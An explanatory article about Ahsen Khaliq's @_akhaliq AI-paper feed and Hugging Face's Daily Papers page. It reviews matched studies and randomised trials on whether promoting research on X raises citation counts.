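# Ahsen Khaliq's @_akhaliq posts and how attention is shared among AI papers

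## Who AK is and how a preprint reaches his feed

Ahsen Khaliq, known as AK, posts new AI papers every day on X, formerly Twitter, as @_akhaliq. His account had about 503,600 followers in June 2026. It is a curator account, meaning one that regularly shares other people's work with a large audience. He works for Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models, datasets and demos, and helps choose the research for Daily Papers, the company's page of new AI papers.

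Most of what he posts is preprints, which are papers released before peer review. In AI, they usually appear on arXiv, a free online server. A new preprint has no citations and usually no referee's report, and many readers may first hear of it from AK's post. Researchers disagree about how much such a post does for a paper. It may bring readers and citations that the paper would otherwise have missed, an effect called amplification. Or AK may pick papers that would have done well anyway, which would make the gap between posted and unposted papers a selection effect. Both can be true at once, and how a paper gets into the feed affects how much of each to expect.

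### AK's work at Hugging Face

AK works on Gradio, a tool for making simple web pages where people who don't program can try a machine-learning model. Abubakar Abid, the team's lead, gave a tour of it in the Practical AI podcast episode *Quick, beautiful web UIs for ML apps*, which also covered the project's move to Hugging Face. Much of AK's public work is building demos around other people's research. His Hugging Face profile lists him in groups for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2022, 2023 and 2026, for several computer vision and graphics conferences, and for individual models such as the object detector YOLOv7.

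For ICLR 2024, another large machine-learning conference, Hugging Face hosted a site with every accepted paper and its models, datasets and demos. ICLR's notice, *Hugging Face Demo Site*, directed authors' questions to Ahsen's Hugging Face address. So authors have had reasons to write to him other than his following on X.

AK does not appear to have published views on AI safety. His record consists of the papers he chooses to share. The research interests field on his Hugging Face profile shows only the default "None yet".

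### Why readers want a filter

*Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts arXiv's intake at nearly 30,000 submissions a month. That is about a thousand a day, and spending one minute on each abstract would take more than sixteen hours. The total includes physics, mathematics and other fields, but Rogge (2026), a Hugging Face engineer, still spoke of hundreds of research papers a day in the talk *How I automate my own job at Hugging Face using agents*. Readers don't have time for them all, so they leave part of the choice to a keyword alert or a curator account. When half a million people follow the same account, its choices start to matter to authors too.

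Few accounts do this on AK's scale. In *Position*, a study of whether sharing raises citations, Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) looked for accounts on X that shared fresh preprints, posted about papers regularly, did not focus on self-promotion and had a large audience. Only AK and Aran Komatsuzaki met all four conditions. The team found links to 9,171 different papers in AK's feed from December 2018 to October 2023, and to 1,273 in Komatsuzaki's. AK's total averages about five papers a day, though his pace may have changed over that period. He had also posted 65% of Komatsuzaki's papers, leaving about 450 that he had not shared.

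Half of the papers the two accounts shared went out within 24 hours of appearing on arXiv, and 95% within a week. That soon after release, AK can hardly use citations to choose papers, and he can use reviews only when authors waited for a conference's decision before uploading. He is left with the title, the abstract, the figures, the authors' names and employers, and whatever people are already saying about the paper. These also help a paper find readers without him, which makes his influence hard to measure.

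### What is in a post

A post by AK usually consists of a paper's title, a figure or short video, and a link. Traeai, a Chinese-language site that collects posts about AI, lists his 2026 post on LoopCoder-v2 with only the title as its text, "LoopCoder-v2 Only Loop Once for Efficient Test-Time Computation Scaling". A separate post in the same listing contains only the word "paper" and a link, so a reader who sees only the post with the title may have to look further for the paper.

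Someone who knows the field can guess from that title that the model writes code, runs part of its computation in a loop, and is meant to get more out of the computing it does while answering (as opposed to during training). The title doesn't show how large the gain is, what the authors compared their model with, or whether anyone can download it. A figure may fill some of these gaps if it is a chart of results rather than a diagram of the method.

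The summaries that traeai attaches to the posts show how little information the posts contain. The one for LoopCoder-v2 more or less repeats the title in Chinese: fewer loops, better performance. Another, for a post about a video-understanding method, includes the complaint that the content is rather brief and short on implementation details.

In 2024 a post by AK could still include part of the abstract under the title. An abstract normally sets out the problem, the method and the main result, so readers could often tell without leaving X whether the paper was relevant to their own work. This was more useful than a title alone, but only to a point, because authors tend to open an abstract with the motivation and keep the numbers for the end, so a partial abstract can easily stop before the result. The abstract is also the authors' own account of what they achieved.

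Readers cannot judge from either kind of post whether a result holds up, and AK does not give his own verdict. Followers can see that he picked the paper but have to guess why. The 2026 posts contain less information, which probably also helps papers with a catchy name or a striking video.

### How a paper gets onto Daily Papers

Through Daily Papers, authors can get a paper featured without AK noticing it on X. *Exploring the Daily Papers Page on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2024) credited the selection to "AK and researchers from the community", and the community's part follows formal rules.

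A new arXiv preprint needs a paper page on Hugging Face, which has room for comments and links to related models and datasets. Its author can create the page with a click, a step Hugging Face calls indexing. Hugging Face also indexes a paper whenever someone mentions it in the documentation of a model or dataset on the site, as Rogge explained. A paper page alone does not put a paper on Daily Papers, and a great many papers have only the page.

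Next she claims the paper as hers. Hugging Face automatically tries to match papers to users by email address, according to its documentation, *Paper Pages*. If that fails, she clicks on her name in the list of authors and requests the match. Her name and email address typically have to agree with those on the paper. Staff review some claims by hand, which can take a few days, according to *Papers*, a help post on the company's forum. That is a long wait for an author who hopes to be noticed in the first week.

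Hugging Face (2025), in *A Guide to Hugging Face's Papers Page*, opened submission to all users who have claimed a paper and invited them to submit other people's work as well as their own. A submitter therefore needs to have written one paper that is on arXiv, which excludes casual visitors but does not screen for quality. Submitters can add images or a video, and *huggingface-papers*, Hugging Face's instructions for software that uses the site, lists these among the data stored for each paper.

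Users may submit work that is not theirs, so a paper can appear on Daily Papers without its authors doing anything. This happened to the team behind the paper Cura 1T in August 2026. Another user had submitted it, and the team had to ask on the forum, in *Can you help adding our Cura 1T HF paper to organization*, how to attach it to their organisation's page.

After submission, a paper competes for upvotes, which registered users give to papers they want others to see. Users can also comment and tag the authors to draw them into a discussion. Subscribers receive the latest papers by email every weekday. Hugging Face counted just over 12,000 subscribers in September 2024, far fewer than AK's followers on X, but people who asked for a daily email may well read it more carefully than people scrolling through a feed.

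The Daily Papers page has become much busier since it began. Du and colleagues counted 259 papers in May 2023, when their records start, and 923 in October 2025, the peak. The page averaged 18.8 papers on weekdays and 3.3 on weekend days over the whole period. They estimate that this is 2–3% of all arXiv papers. The share of AI papers must be higher, because arXiv also covers other sciences. The page is still less selective than AK's own feed was when Weissburg and colleagues counted about five papers a day in it, and appearing on the page does not guarantee a post from him.

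A paper on the page can also reach readers on X in other ways. Rogge set up an automated X account called Daily Papers (@HuggingPapers). Its software selects papers and new releases on Hugging Face and posts one every four hours, or sooner when something notable comes out, using Google's Gemini model to choose the picture. The account had recently passed 90,000 followers when Rogge gave his talk in 2026. An author whom AK passes over can therefore still reach a large audience without anyone having chosen the paper. The overlap also makes AK's influence harder to measure, since a paper may get his post, the automated post and a place in the email digest within a day or two.

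Hugging Face has also gained readers from Papers with Code, a site that linked papers to the software behind them. Meta bought the site, which later went offline. According to Hugging Face, the old address led to its own page of trending papers by November 2025. Rogge has since begun to revive the site at a new address, with benchmark results and explanations of technical terms.

### How authors seek a post

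AK invites requests on his X profile, which has carried the words "dm for promo" ("dm" means direct message) next to a link to the Daily Papers submission page. "Promo" may just mean a post, and the phrase is not evidence that anyone pays. It does show that some of the papers he sees come from authors who want him to see them. Those authors know about the account and are willing to ask, and they may differ from other authors in ways that also affect how widely their work is read and cited. For example, an author who is good at publicity will probably promote a paper elsewhere too.

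The link beside the invitation directs authors to the public queue, which AK has worked to make easier to join. In January 2025 he and Rogge asked Hugging Face's developers for a command that would let authors submit papers to Daily Papers from their own programs. The request came up again that June, when an author who signs as kev95 (2025) asked for help on the company's forum. The site had rejected kev95's new preprint, saying it could not find the paper, although anyone could open it on arXiv. Another user suspected a fault in the submission system. This small episode suggests that authors care enough about a place on the page to pursue one.

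### What Hugging Face gains

Weissburg and colleagues collected papers from the two feeds by searching for links to arXiv and to Hugging Face's paper pages, because a post could use either. The choice matters to Hugging Face, AK's employer, because a paper page brings readers to its own site, one click from the models, datasets and demos connected with the paper, instead of sending them to arXiv.

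The company wants those models and datasets on its own servers, and Rogge was frank about how hard it works to get them there. He belongs to its community science team, and AK's profile lists a group of the same name. Researchers often leave their files on services like Google Drive or Dropbox, where others have trouble finding them. Rogge used to write to these researchers one by one. Since 2024, a program has done it for him. Every night it reads hundreds of new arXiv papers, looks for files that are not yet on Hugging Face, and posts requests to the authors on GitHub, where most of them keep their code. A second program now answers the replies. The requests go out under his name, and he does not disclose that software writes them, because he expects authors would close a bot's request unread. Out of thousands, he reported two hostile answers. The makers of PaddleOCR, a family of models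 that read text in images, moved all their models to Hugging Face after receiving one of these requests.

Rogge called the arrangement a win for both sides. For many authors it probably is, since hosting is free and makes their work easier to find. Hugging Face gains too, because more models bring more users, and it sells services to them. AK's links to paper pages also help bring in users, whatever his reasons for choosing the papers. The company has more to gain from a link to a paper with a model or demo to try than from a link to a theoretical result with nothing to download. That is a reason to look at which kinds of paper he posts, but the links alone can't show that the company's interest affects his choices.

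## The case that posts raise citations

Researchers can only cite papers they know about. A few of the people who first hear of a paper from AK will cite it in papers of their own, where other people come across it. If that is how it works, extra attention in the first week could still be adding citations years later.

Weissburg and colleagues noted on their conference poster that over 95% of the papers AK and Komatsuzaki shared had no citations when they were posted, which is consistent with the posts raising citations. But the two may have been good at spotting papers that would have been cited often anyway. Two large studies have tried to separate these explanations without a randomised trial, by comparing posted papers with similar unposted ones.

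### Finding a partner for each posted paper

In *Tweets to Citations*, an earlier version of *Position*, Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) matched each posted paper with a control, the most similar unposted paper they could find. They assumed that a paper's citations depend mostly on its age, quality, topic and the prominence of its authors. Age is easy to measure. For quality, they used the conference or journal that published the paper, reasoning that papers from the same venue and year had met about the same standard.

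For every posted paper, the team gathered the other papers from the same venue and year on Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research. Candidates had to be in the same range as the posted paper for number of authors and for the citation counts and h-indexes of the first and most prominent authors. (An author with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.) The team then matched the remaining candidates by topic. A language model converted each title and abstract into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar subjects, and an algorithm chose the set of pairs with the smallest total distance between lists. The team found matches for 6,890 of the papers AK posted, about three quarters of them, and for 955 of those Komatsuzaki posted.

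Some of the pairs look well matched. In the team's random sample from Komatsuzaki's feed, a paper on whether language models can identify references they have invented is paired with one on finding evidence for language models' answers. Other pairs are much looser. A paper measuring how much training text language models memorise is paired with one on data augmentation, which enlarges a data set by adding altered copies. A paper on a Microsoft system for scheduling AI work across the whole planet is paired with one on running machine learning on tiny devices. In each of these last two pairs, one paper could easily have drawn more attention than the other, whoever posted it.

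The matching also leaves out the authors' employers because the team's records of them were too incomplete. A paper from a famous lab gets attention with or without a post, and AK can see the lab's name when he chooses what to post. Author citation counts partly account for this, but a new hire at a famous lab may have few citations.

Another gap is that the team matched controls on year of publication but not on whether or when they had appeared on arXiv, while every paper in the two feeds had a preprint there. A control that came out only in conference proceedings, months later in the same year, had less time to collect citations.

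The team took its author figures from Semantic Scholar and did not describe adjusting them to the date of the post, so an author's total may include citations to the posted paper. This probably shrinks the measured citation gap, because a student whose posted paper drew many citations looks like an established researcher in the data and is matched with someone who already was one. The team also got consistent results when it dropped author characteristics from the matching, so this flaw is unlikely to have created the gap.

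### How large the gap is

The papers AK posted had a median of 24 citations, against 14 for their controls. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12. A few very highly cited papers could not produce differences like these, because they have little effect on a median. Chance is not a plausible explanation for either AK's gap or Komatsuzaki's. The samples are large enough that the 95% intervals for AK are narrow, at 23 to 25 for the posted papers and 13 to 15 for the controls.

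In their abstract, Weissburg and colleagues described median citation counts as "2-3 times higher" for shared papers. That holds for papers shared by Komatsuzaki, where the ratio is about 2.6. For papers shared by AK, whose posts make up most of the data, the ratio is about 1.7. The lower figure is the better estimate of the citation difference associated with a post by AK.

The difference between the two accounts suggests that posts may not explain the whole citation gap. Komatsuzaki posted about a seventh as many papers as AK, so he was presumably pickier, and a pickier curator would show a larger gap even if posts had no effect. But AK had also posted most of the papers Komatsuzaki posted, so many of them were promoted twice, which could also explain the difference in medians.

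A citation gap of this size can remain after matching. *Estimating the Causal Effect of Early ArXiving on Paper Acceptance* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared ICLR conference submissions that were on arXiv before the review deadline with submissions that were not. Elazar's team matched them on 18 characteristics, including the rank of the authors' institutions, which Weissburg's team could not use. The early papers still collected about twice as many citations over three years. Elazar's team read this as a sign that the early papers were better in ways the matching had missed. Weissburg's team found a smaller gap for papers AK posted and thought that his posts had caused at least part of it. To justify that reading, Weissburg's team needed a step beyond matching, and borrowed one from Elazar's team.

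### Subtracting hidden quality

Weissburg's team chose a second outcome to compare, the scores that referees give to conference submissions. These scores depend on a paper's hidden quality, but a post should not change them. If posted papers also score higher, the difference must come from quality, and researchers can subtract it from the difference in citations.

The calculation uses percentages. A paper counts as highly cited if its citations are above some threshold, and as highly rated if its average review score is above another. The estimated effect of a post is then

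effect = (Y₁ − N₁) − (Y₀ − N₀)

where Y₁ is the percentage of posted papers that are highly cited and N₁ the percentage that are highly rated. Y₀ and N₀ are the same percentages for the controls.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of posted papers and 41% of controls are highly cited, a gap of 19 points. Suppose also that 51% of posted papers and 49% of controls are highly rated, a 2-point difference in quality. Adjusting for this difference lowers the estimate to (60 − 51) − (41 − 49) = 17 points.

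Before subtraction, the real gaps for the two accounts combined were 19 points when "highly cited" meant above the median, 16 points for the top quarter and 9 points for the top tenth. After subtracting, Weissburg and colleagues got smaller estimates at all three thresholds, but none of the 95% intervals included zero. They concluded that sharing by the two accounts raises citations.

The team also concluded that a post helps less at the top, since the gap between posted papers and controls shrinks from 19 percentage points at the median to 9 at the top tenth. That is doubtful, because only a tenth of papers can be in the top tenth, which limits how large the gap can be. If the team set its thresholds on posted papers and controls together, posted papers had a larger relative advantage at the top. About 14.5% of them reached the top tenth, compared with 5.5% of controls, or 2.6 times as many.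 About 59.5% reached the top half, compared with 40.5% of controls, or about 1.5 times as many.

### Whether review scores can do the job

The team had scores for both papers in only 939 of its 7,222 pairs, because the scores came from just eight major conferences. Citations in this smaller group did not differ detectably from those in the full set, which is somewhat reassuring. The scores of posted papers and controls did not differ detectably either, so the subtraction could remove little. The result therefore depends on whether papers with equal scores are equal in quality, or at least in the qualities that attract citations.

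The method assumes that hidden quality shifts citations and review scores by the same amount. In the invented example, suppose AK is good at spotting papers that people will want to build on, and that this alone accounts for 12 points in citations but only 2 in review scores. The true effect of his posts would then be 7 points, but the formula would still give 17.

Most of the evidence suggests that review scores predict citations poorly, especially among papers that a conference has accepted. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) reports a correlation between scores and citations of 0.148 for 4,920 accepted ICLR papers (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), and about 0.1 or less for three years of NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), the programme chairs of NeurIPS 2014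 found no correlation among the roughly 400 papers their conference had published, though they did find one among 680 rejected papers. Weissburg's team matched papers by venue, so it was mostly comparing papers accepted by the same conference, where scores seem to be least informative.

*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) offers some evidence the other way, with a correlation of 0.568 in a small ICLR sample and 0.430 among the accepted papers in that sample. If that held more widely, the subtraction would be much more useful, but the result looks like an outlier next to those from larger samples.

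Referees miss something that other people can see. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) asked researchers who had submitted several papers to the 2023 ICML conference to rank their own work, and counted citations over the following 16 months. Among accepted papers, those that authors ranked highest averaged 27.4 citations and those they ranked lowest averaged 13.8. When the papers were split by referees' final scores instead, the higher-scored group averaged 25.6 and the lower-scored group 17.6, a difference that could be due to chance. The most cited paper had 979 citations. Its authors had ranked it first, but referees had scored it below the authors' other submissions.

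This matters for AK because he takes requests. Authors probably ask him to post the paper they believe in most, and Su's results suggest that they are often right. A twofold difference between an author's best and worst papers is as large as the gap Weissburg's team found for AK. Matching on the author's standing can't remove this difference, because both papers have the same author, and matching on review scores would remove only part of it.

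Timeliness may be another hidden factor. AK is more likely to notice a paper on a subject that is widely discussed that week, and the paper is also more likely to be cited, but a referee reading it two months later has no particular reason to score it higher. Weissburg's team listed hype among the hidden factors it hoped to remove, but review scores seem poorly suited to removing it.

The subtraction could also err in the opposite direction, by removing part of a real effect. AK often posts a preprint before referees have finished reviewing it. Some of them will see the post, learn who wrote the paper, and perhaps score it higher as a result. This error is probably small, because Elazar's team estimated that being on arXiv before review raised a paper's chance of acceptance by less than 4 percentage points in seven of nine versions of its analysis, and a post on X is only one way for a referee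 to come across a preprint.

The subtraction rules out the simple explanation that AK just posts the papers referees like best. It is much weaker evidence against the explanation that he, or the authors who write to him, can tell which papers other researchers will want.

### When anyone posts a paper on X

In *Effects of Research Paper Promotion via ArXiv and X*, Bagchi, Malmi and Grabowicz (2025) asked more broadly whether papers gain citations when anyone posts them. They counted the citations that 18,113 computer science papers, mostly from leading conferences, received in the five years after each first appeared. They ran the same analysis on physics journal articles.

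They built two statistical models instead of pairing papers. One predicts a paper's citations from its characteristics and whether anyone posted it. The other predicts whether anyone posted it. Their main method combines the two and estimates the average effect correctly if either model is correct, provided the team has measured everything that affects both posting and citations. The characteristics included the authors' citations and h-indexes, the conference and its rating, the subfield and the date.

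By this method, a post went with 44.4 more citations over five years in computer science, give or take 8.0, which is 58% of the average paper's count. In physics the figure was 6.9, give or take 3.5, or 29% of the average. Among computer science papers that someone had posted, those posted by one of their own authors gained a further 28.4, give or take 11.2. (These are averages, which a few very successful papers can pull up, so they are not comparable with the difference of 10 between AK's medians.)

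Two other results support the idea that posts start a chain of readers. The yearly gain in computer science grew from 1.5 citations in the first year to 4.9 in the second, 9.9 in the third and about 14 in the fourth and fifth, while in physics it stayed between 1 and 2. Bagchi and colleagues took this as a sign that word of mouth matters more in computer science. Posts were also associated with 7.6 more citations that Semantic Scholar's software marks as highly influential, meaning that the citing paper appears to make real use of the earlier one. That increase was 68% of the average, so the gain was not all passing mentions, although the researchers had expected posts to do less for these citations. Selection could also produce both patterns, because a better paper pulls further ahead every year, particularly in a fast-growing field, and people build on it more.

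Bagchi's study is weaker than Weissburg's at showing that posts came before citations. The team counted a paper as posted if it had at least one post, and justified this with an earlier finding that most posts come on the day of publication or the day after. But a paper may get its first post years later because it has become well known, and in that case the citations have caused the post. The comparison group is also small and perhaps unusual. Of the computer science papers with data, 13,564 had a post and only 2,929, fewer than one in five, had none.

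A more technical problem is that the study's controls nearly reveal whether a paper was posted, which affects the size of the estimate. To allow for differences in audience, the team controlled for the total number of followers of everyone who posted the paper, which is zero for an unposted paper. It also controlled for whether an author or a regular poster of papers had shared it, which can only be true of a posted paper. The model that predicts posting had an AUC of 0.97, which means that for a random pair of one posted and one unposted paper, it gives the posted one the higher probability 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

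High accuracy is a weakness here because it means that almost no unposted papers resemble the posted ones. Such papers are needed to estimate what would have happened without a post. Where they are missing, the estimate relies on extrapolation, and the few papers that look like exceptions can have a very large influence on the result.

The team's second method uses only the model of citations. It predicts each paper's count twice, once as if someone had posted it and once as if nobody had, and averages the differences across papers. The results are in an appendix.

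| Extra citations over five years | Main method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science, anyone posts | 44.4 ± 8.0 | 11.9 ± 1.9 |
| Computer science, an author posts | 28.4 ± 11.2 | 14.8 ± 8.9 |
| Physics, anyone posts | 6.9 ± 3.5 | 2.0 ± 0.2 |
| Physics, an author posts | 0.8 ± 3.9 | 3.1 ± 1.0 |

Bagchi's team described the two sets of results as qualitatively the same, and for computer science they do agree in direction, but not in size. The main estimate of 44 extra citations per post is almost four times the second estimate of 12, and their margins of error are far apart, so 44 is best read as an upper estimate. Even 12 extra citations would be well worth having, but the second method relies on the same controls and has the same trouble with late posts.

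The papers are also old, because the team used only those from 2017 or earlier to have five full years of citations. The first paper link that Weissburg's team found in AK's feed dates from December 2018, so none of these papers got a post from him in its first week. Bagchi's team also didn't estimate what a curator account adds, since it used such accounts only as a control. Posting has become far more common in computer science since these papers came out. When most papers get a post from somebody, a post probably brings fewer extra readers than it used to, and the account's number of followers may matter more.

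## The case that posts add little

Sceptics attribute most of the citation gap between posted and unposted papers to selection, meaning that exciting and timely research attracts both posts and citations. Branch, Côté and colleagues (2024) call this explanation "good papers are good" in *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*.

In *Twitter Predicts Citation Rates of Ecological Research*, which covers 1,599 articles, the number of posts about an article predicted its citations but the size of the posts' audience did not. If posts work by putting a paper in front of people, a post to many followers should do more than a post to few, so the result fits the sceptical view that each post is mainly a sign that one more person liked the paper. The evidence is weak, though. Articles with more posts also tended to have larger audiences, so the two are hard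 to separate, and no article with a single post had an audience above 10,939.

Sceptics also point out that clicks don't necessarily lead to citations. A follower may enjoy a paper but never publish on its subject, and one who does would probably have found the paper anyway. Statistical adjustment can't settle how often that happens, but trials that randomly select which papers to post can, at least for the papers and accounts they include.

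### Eleven scientists and 550 papers

Branch and colleagues, eleven life scientists with popular Twitter accounts, ran the trial that comes closest to ordinary posting. Each scientist took one journal. In each round, a coordinator drew five of the journal's new papers at random, and the scientist posted about one and left the other four as controls. Ten rounds per journal, between December 2018 and April 2020, gave them 110 posted papers and 440 controls. They wrote the posts in their usual style, with a short summary, a picture and a link, and didn't tell their followers about the experiment.

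The eleven accounts had about 168,000 followers between them at the start and 223,000 at the end. No paper reached that whole audience, because only one of the scientists posted each paper. The average account had 15,000 followers at the start and 20,000 at the end.

The posts did bring readers. In the five journals with download figures, posted papers had 3.9 times as many downloads as controls on the day of the post and 2.6 times as many the day after. After that, the difference was smaller and varied a lot between journals. Posted papers also got about twice as many tweets over three years, 24.0 against 11.7, so other people were sharing them too.

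After three years, posted papers had been cited only slightly more than controls. They averaged 13.4 citations on Google Scholar, compared with 12.0 for controls, a difference of 12%. On Web of Science, which counts fewer sources, the averages were 8.6 and 8.0, a difference of 7%. Either difference could easily be due to chance.

Branch's team could also have missed a small real effect. It estimated that it would have needed at least 330 posted papers to detect a 12% gain and 770 to detect a 7% gain. The reported p-values imply that the data are compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of about 30%. The top of that range is well below Bagchi's main estimate of 58% for computer science, but the range includes Bagchi's lower estimate of about 16%. The team's remark that the scientific literature seems resilient to "attention gaming on social media" is therefore stronger than the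 data support.

The effect may have been so small because few people clicked through to the paper. An average post had 2,973 views and 18 clicks. For 18 clicks to yield 1.4 extra citations, one in thirteen of the people who clicked would have to cite the paper, which is a lot to expect from an audience that includes many non-scientists. Accounts with more followers did not reliably get more clicks. The largest account, with more than 39,000 followers at the start, averaged 2.3 clicks a post, while Branch's own, with fewer than 10,000, averaged 54.

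### When journals post their own papers

Most of the other trials relied on journals' accounts, which tend to be small. *If I tweet will you cite later?* (Tonia, Van Oyen and colleagues, 2020) followed 130 articles from a public health journal for two to four years. The journal had promoted a random half of them on its blog, Twitter and Facebook, three times each. Promoted articles averaged 428 downloads and 4.11 citations, against 423 and 3.65 for the rest. Neither difference was significant, and the team's first report, in 2016, had found no significant difference either. The journal had only 403 Twitter followers when the trial began.

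Neurosurgeons tested posts much closer to AK's. The journal *Acta Neurochirurgica* randomly chose 89 of 177 articles and posted once about each, with the title, a figure, a link and some hashtags. After four and a half years, the posted articles averaged 12.8 citations and the others 16.5 (Schmidt, Theiler and colleagues, 2025, *Does social media promotion influence citation counts?*). The difference could be chance, so the posts probably did no harm, but the 95% interval rules out a gain of more than about 5%. This is the strongest null result of the group, though this account was small too, with about 3,500 followers in 2023.

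A trial of 162 articles from a heart journal had a similar result. *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles* reports a median of one citation after a year for both promoted and unpromoted articles, and no significant difference in how many people had saved them in Mendeley, a program for organising references.

These trials are weaker evidence against AK's influence than they look, because the posts seem to have brought hardly any extra readers, so the trials can't show whether more readers would have led to more citations. Downloads in the public health trial were almost identical in the two groups. Neurosurgery articles had no more website visits with a post than without one, and *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing*, the earlier report on the same articles, shows no rise in PDF downloads over two years.

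Tonia's team had one example of a far larger audience. Posts about its 2016 paper on the trial may have reached more than a million Twitter followers. Two years later the paper had 1,100 downloads and six citations, compared with 312 downloads and three citations for typical promoted articles in the trial. It did better than most, but not by as much as the size of its audience would suggest. However, it is a single paper with no control, on a subject that many people on Twitter like to discuss but few publish on.

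### The surgery trial and the dispute over its data

The most striking result in favour of posting comes from heart and chest surgery. In *Does Tweeting Improve Citations?*, Luc, Archer and colleagues (2021) promoted a random half of 112 articles through a network of surgeons on Twitter. One surgeon posted each article and eleven colleagues were supposed to repost it, to a combined 53,000 followers. A year later, the promoted articles had gained an average of 3.1 citations, compared with 0.7 for the others.

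In *Intention to Tweet* (2020), the publishing consultant Phil Davis questioned the result soon after it appeared online. The surgeons had not said where their citation data came from and did not give him their data. He could find tweets for only 23 of the 56 promoted articles, though a reader later reported that the surgeons had released a full list.

Davis then rebuilt the dataset from a list of titles in an earlier paper by the same group, and published the results on The Scholarly Kitchen (2020), a blog about academic publishing. The group had said it used only original research, but the list included sixteen editorials and three reviews. About 2.4 years after publication, promoted articles averaged 5.5 citations and controls 4.9, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was smaller when the editorials and reviews were excluded.

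Luc and two co-authors stood by their results in a letter to the journal, which Davis quoted in *Tweeting-Citations Authors Speak, Finally* (2020). They called the raw data their intellectual property and said they were doing further analyses. They also argued that nobody could recreate their dataset, because citations change constantly and Davis had counted them at a different time.

The timing doesn't explain much. Citations accumulate, so a lead of 2.4 after one year should still be visible later, unless the controls caught up. Davis also counted citations by calendar year and found an average of about 1.5 for both groups in the first year. In the comments, Trevor Branch, who led the life-sciences trial, pointed out that this can't be reconciled with the published figures. Davis would have to have counted the promoted articles' citations earlier than the surgeons did to get 1.5 instead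 of 3.1, and the controls' citations later to get 1.5 instead of 0.7.

The surgeons counted citations gained from a baseline, while Davis counted from publication, but in a randomised trial that slight difference shouldn't make a large lead disappear. According to Davis, all three people who wrote the letter were editors of the journal that published it. A result this large that outsiders can't reproduce shouldn't carry much weight, though none of this shows what went wrong or that anyone acted improperly.

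### Gains from heavier promotion

Branch's team reviewed two other trials that reported gains. In one, the journals of the European Society of Cardiology tweeted a random half of 694 articles, and those articles received 12% more citations than the rest. But the tweeted articles were also free to read for a day, and the difference is not statistically significant once the analysis accounts for how unevenly citations are spread. In the other, the headache journal *Cephalalgia* gave 24 articles a publicity campaign with press releases, custom graphics, and posts on YouTube and Reddit. Two years later, they had 11% to 19% more citations than 24 controls, depending on the database.

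In the largest trial, which did not involve X, the company TrendMD promoted a random half of 3,200 articles for six months by placing links to them beside other articles on journal websites. The promoted articles averaged 50% more citations than the rest after one year and 28% more after three. TrendMD's founders and employees ran the study, and Davis, who got the data for the medical journals, argued on The Scholarly Kitchen (2020) that the averages exaggerated the benefit. One report on heart disease statistics had 1,013 citations. With a method less sensitive to such outliers, the gain in the medical group fell from 82% to 17%, which was still significant.

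TrendMD's links reach people who are already reading a related paper, many of whom are presumably researchers. The company also paid for 96,000 clicks, or 60 per promoted article, about three times as many as a post brought in Branch's trial. So TrendMD's trial is good evidence that extra readers can lead to citations if enough of them work on the subject. It doesn't show whether a post on X brings that kind of reader.

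| Field | Articles promoted / not | Promotion | Follow-up | Average citations, promoted / not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 110 / 440 | One post by a scientist | 3 years | 13.4 / 12.0 |
| Public health | 65 / 65 | Three rounds on blog, Twitter and Facebook | 2–4 years | 4.1 / 3.7 |
| Neurosurgery | 89 / 88 | One post by the journal | 4.5 years | 12.8 / 16.5 |
| Heart medicine, one journal | 80 / 82 | Twitter promotion | 1 year | 1 / 1 (medians) |
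| Heart and chest surgery | 56 / 56 | One post and up to 12 reposts | 1 year | +3.1 / +0.7 (disputed) |
| Heart medicine, several journals | 347 / 347 | One post and a day of free access | 2.5 years | 12% more |
| Headache | 24 / 24 | Full publicity campaign | 2 years | 11–19% more |
| Eight subject areas | 1,600 / 1,600 | Paid links on journal sites | 3 years | 48.1 / 37.5 |

The results of most of these trials are consistent with a true gain of around 10% from social media promotion, with the neurosurgery trial the clearest exception. Most of the trials were too small to distinguish a gain of that size from no gain.

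### Do these results carry over to AI?

None of the trials promoted AI preprints, so someone could accept every null result and still believe that AK's posts matter, mainly because his audience is much larger. Branch's accounts got roughly one click per thousand followers. At that rate, a post to AK's half a million followers would bring about 500 clicks. If one in fifty of those clicks led to a citation that wouldn't otherwise have happened, the post would add ten citations, which equals the gap between the median for AK's papers and the median for their controls. In Branch's trial, the same share of clicks would have added less than half a citation per paper, far too little to detect.

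That calculation is generous to AK, because his audience was presumably smaller during many of the years Weissburg's team studied, and clicks did not rise with followers among Branch's accounts. But the calculation shows that a null result from accounts with 15,000 followers is weak evidence about an account with 500,000.

AI researchers may also depend more on posts to find papers than neurosurgeons do. A new neurosurgery article comes out in a journal that neurosurgeons already follow, while an AI preprint appears on arXiv among all the other papers posted that day, without a journal's name to draw readers.

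Some evidence suggests that a glance at an abstract can change what researchers cite. In *Peer Review and the Diffusion of Ideas*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied 551,000 emails in which a medical journal asked researchers to review a paper. They compared people who clicked to decline, and so had probably seen the title and abstract, with people who never answered. Both groups had cited the paper's corresponding author equally often before the invitation, but afterwards those who clicked cited that author 12% to 14% more.

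In absolute terms this was about 0.002 extra citations per person per year, so it would take 5,000 such readers to add ten citations a year, spread over all the author's work. An editor had also picked these people as suitable reviewers. AK's followers might include 5,000 comparable readers for a paper on training language models, but not for one on a narrower subject. Wang's team also tried a second method, based on whether the email went out at a weekend, and got an effect about ten times as large. It is hard to believe that one glance at an abstract would more than double how often the invitees cited these authors, so the smaller figure seems safer.

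The speed of AI research matters less than it might seem. Slow citation can't explain the null results, because Branch's team waited three years and the neurosurgeons four and a half. Speed could still help if early attention attracts more attention. *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026) tested this with AI agents in place of researchers, giving randomly chosen papers a head start of five selections. The agents then chose those papers 60% of the time, compared with 14% for the same papers without the head start. An early lead can therefore grow among software agents over a short run, but people deciding what to cite in their own work may be harder to sway.

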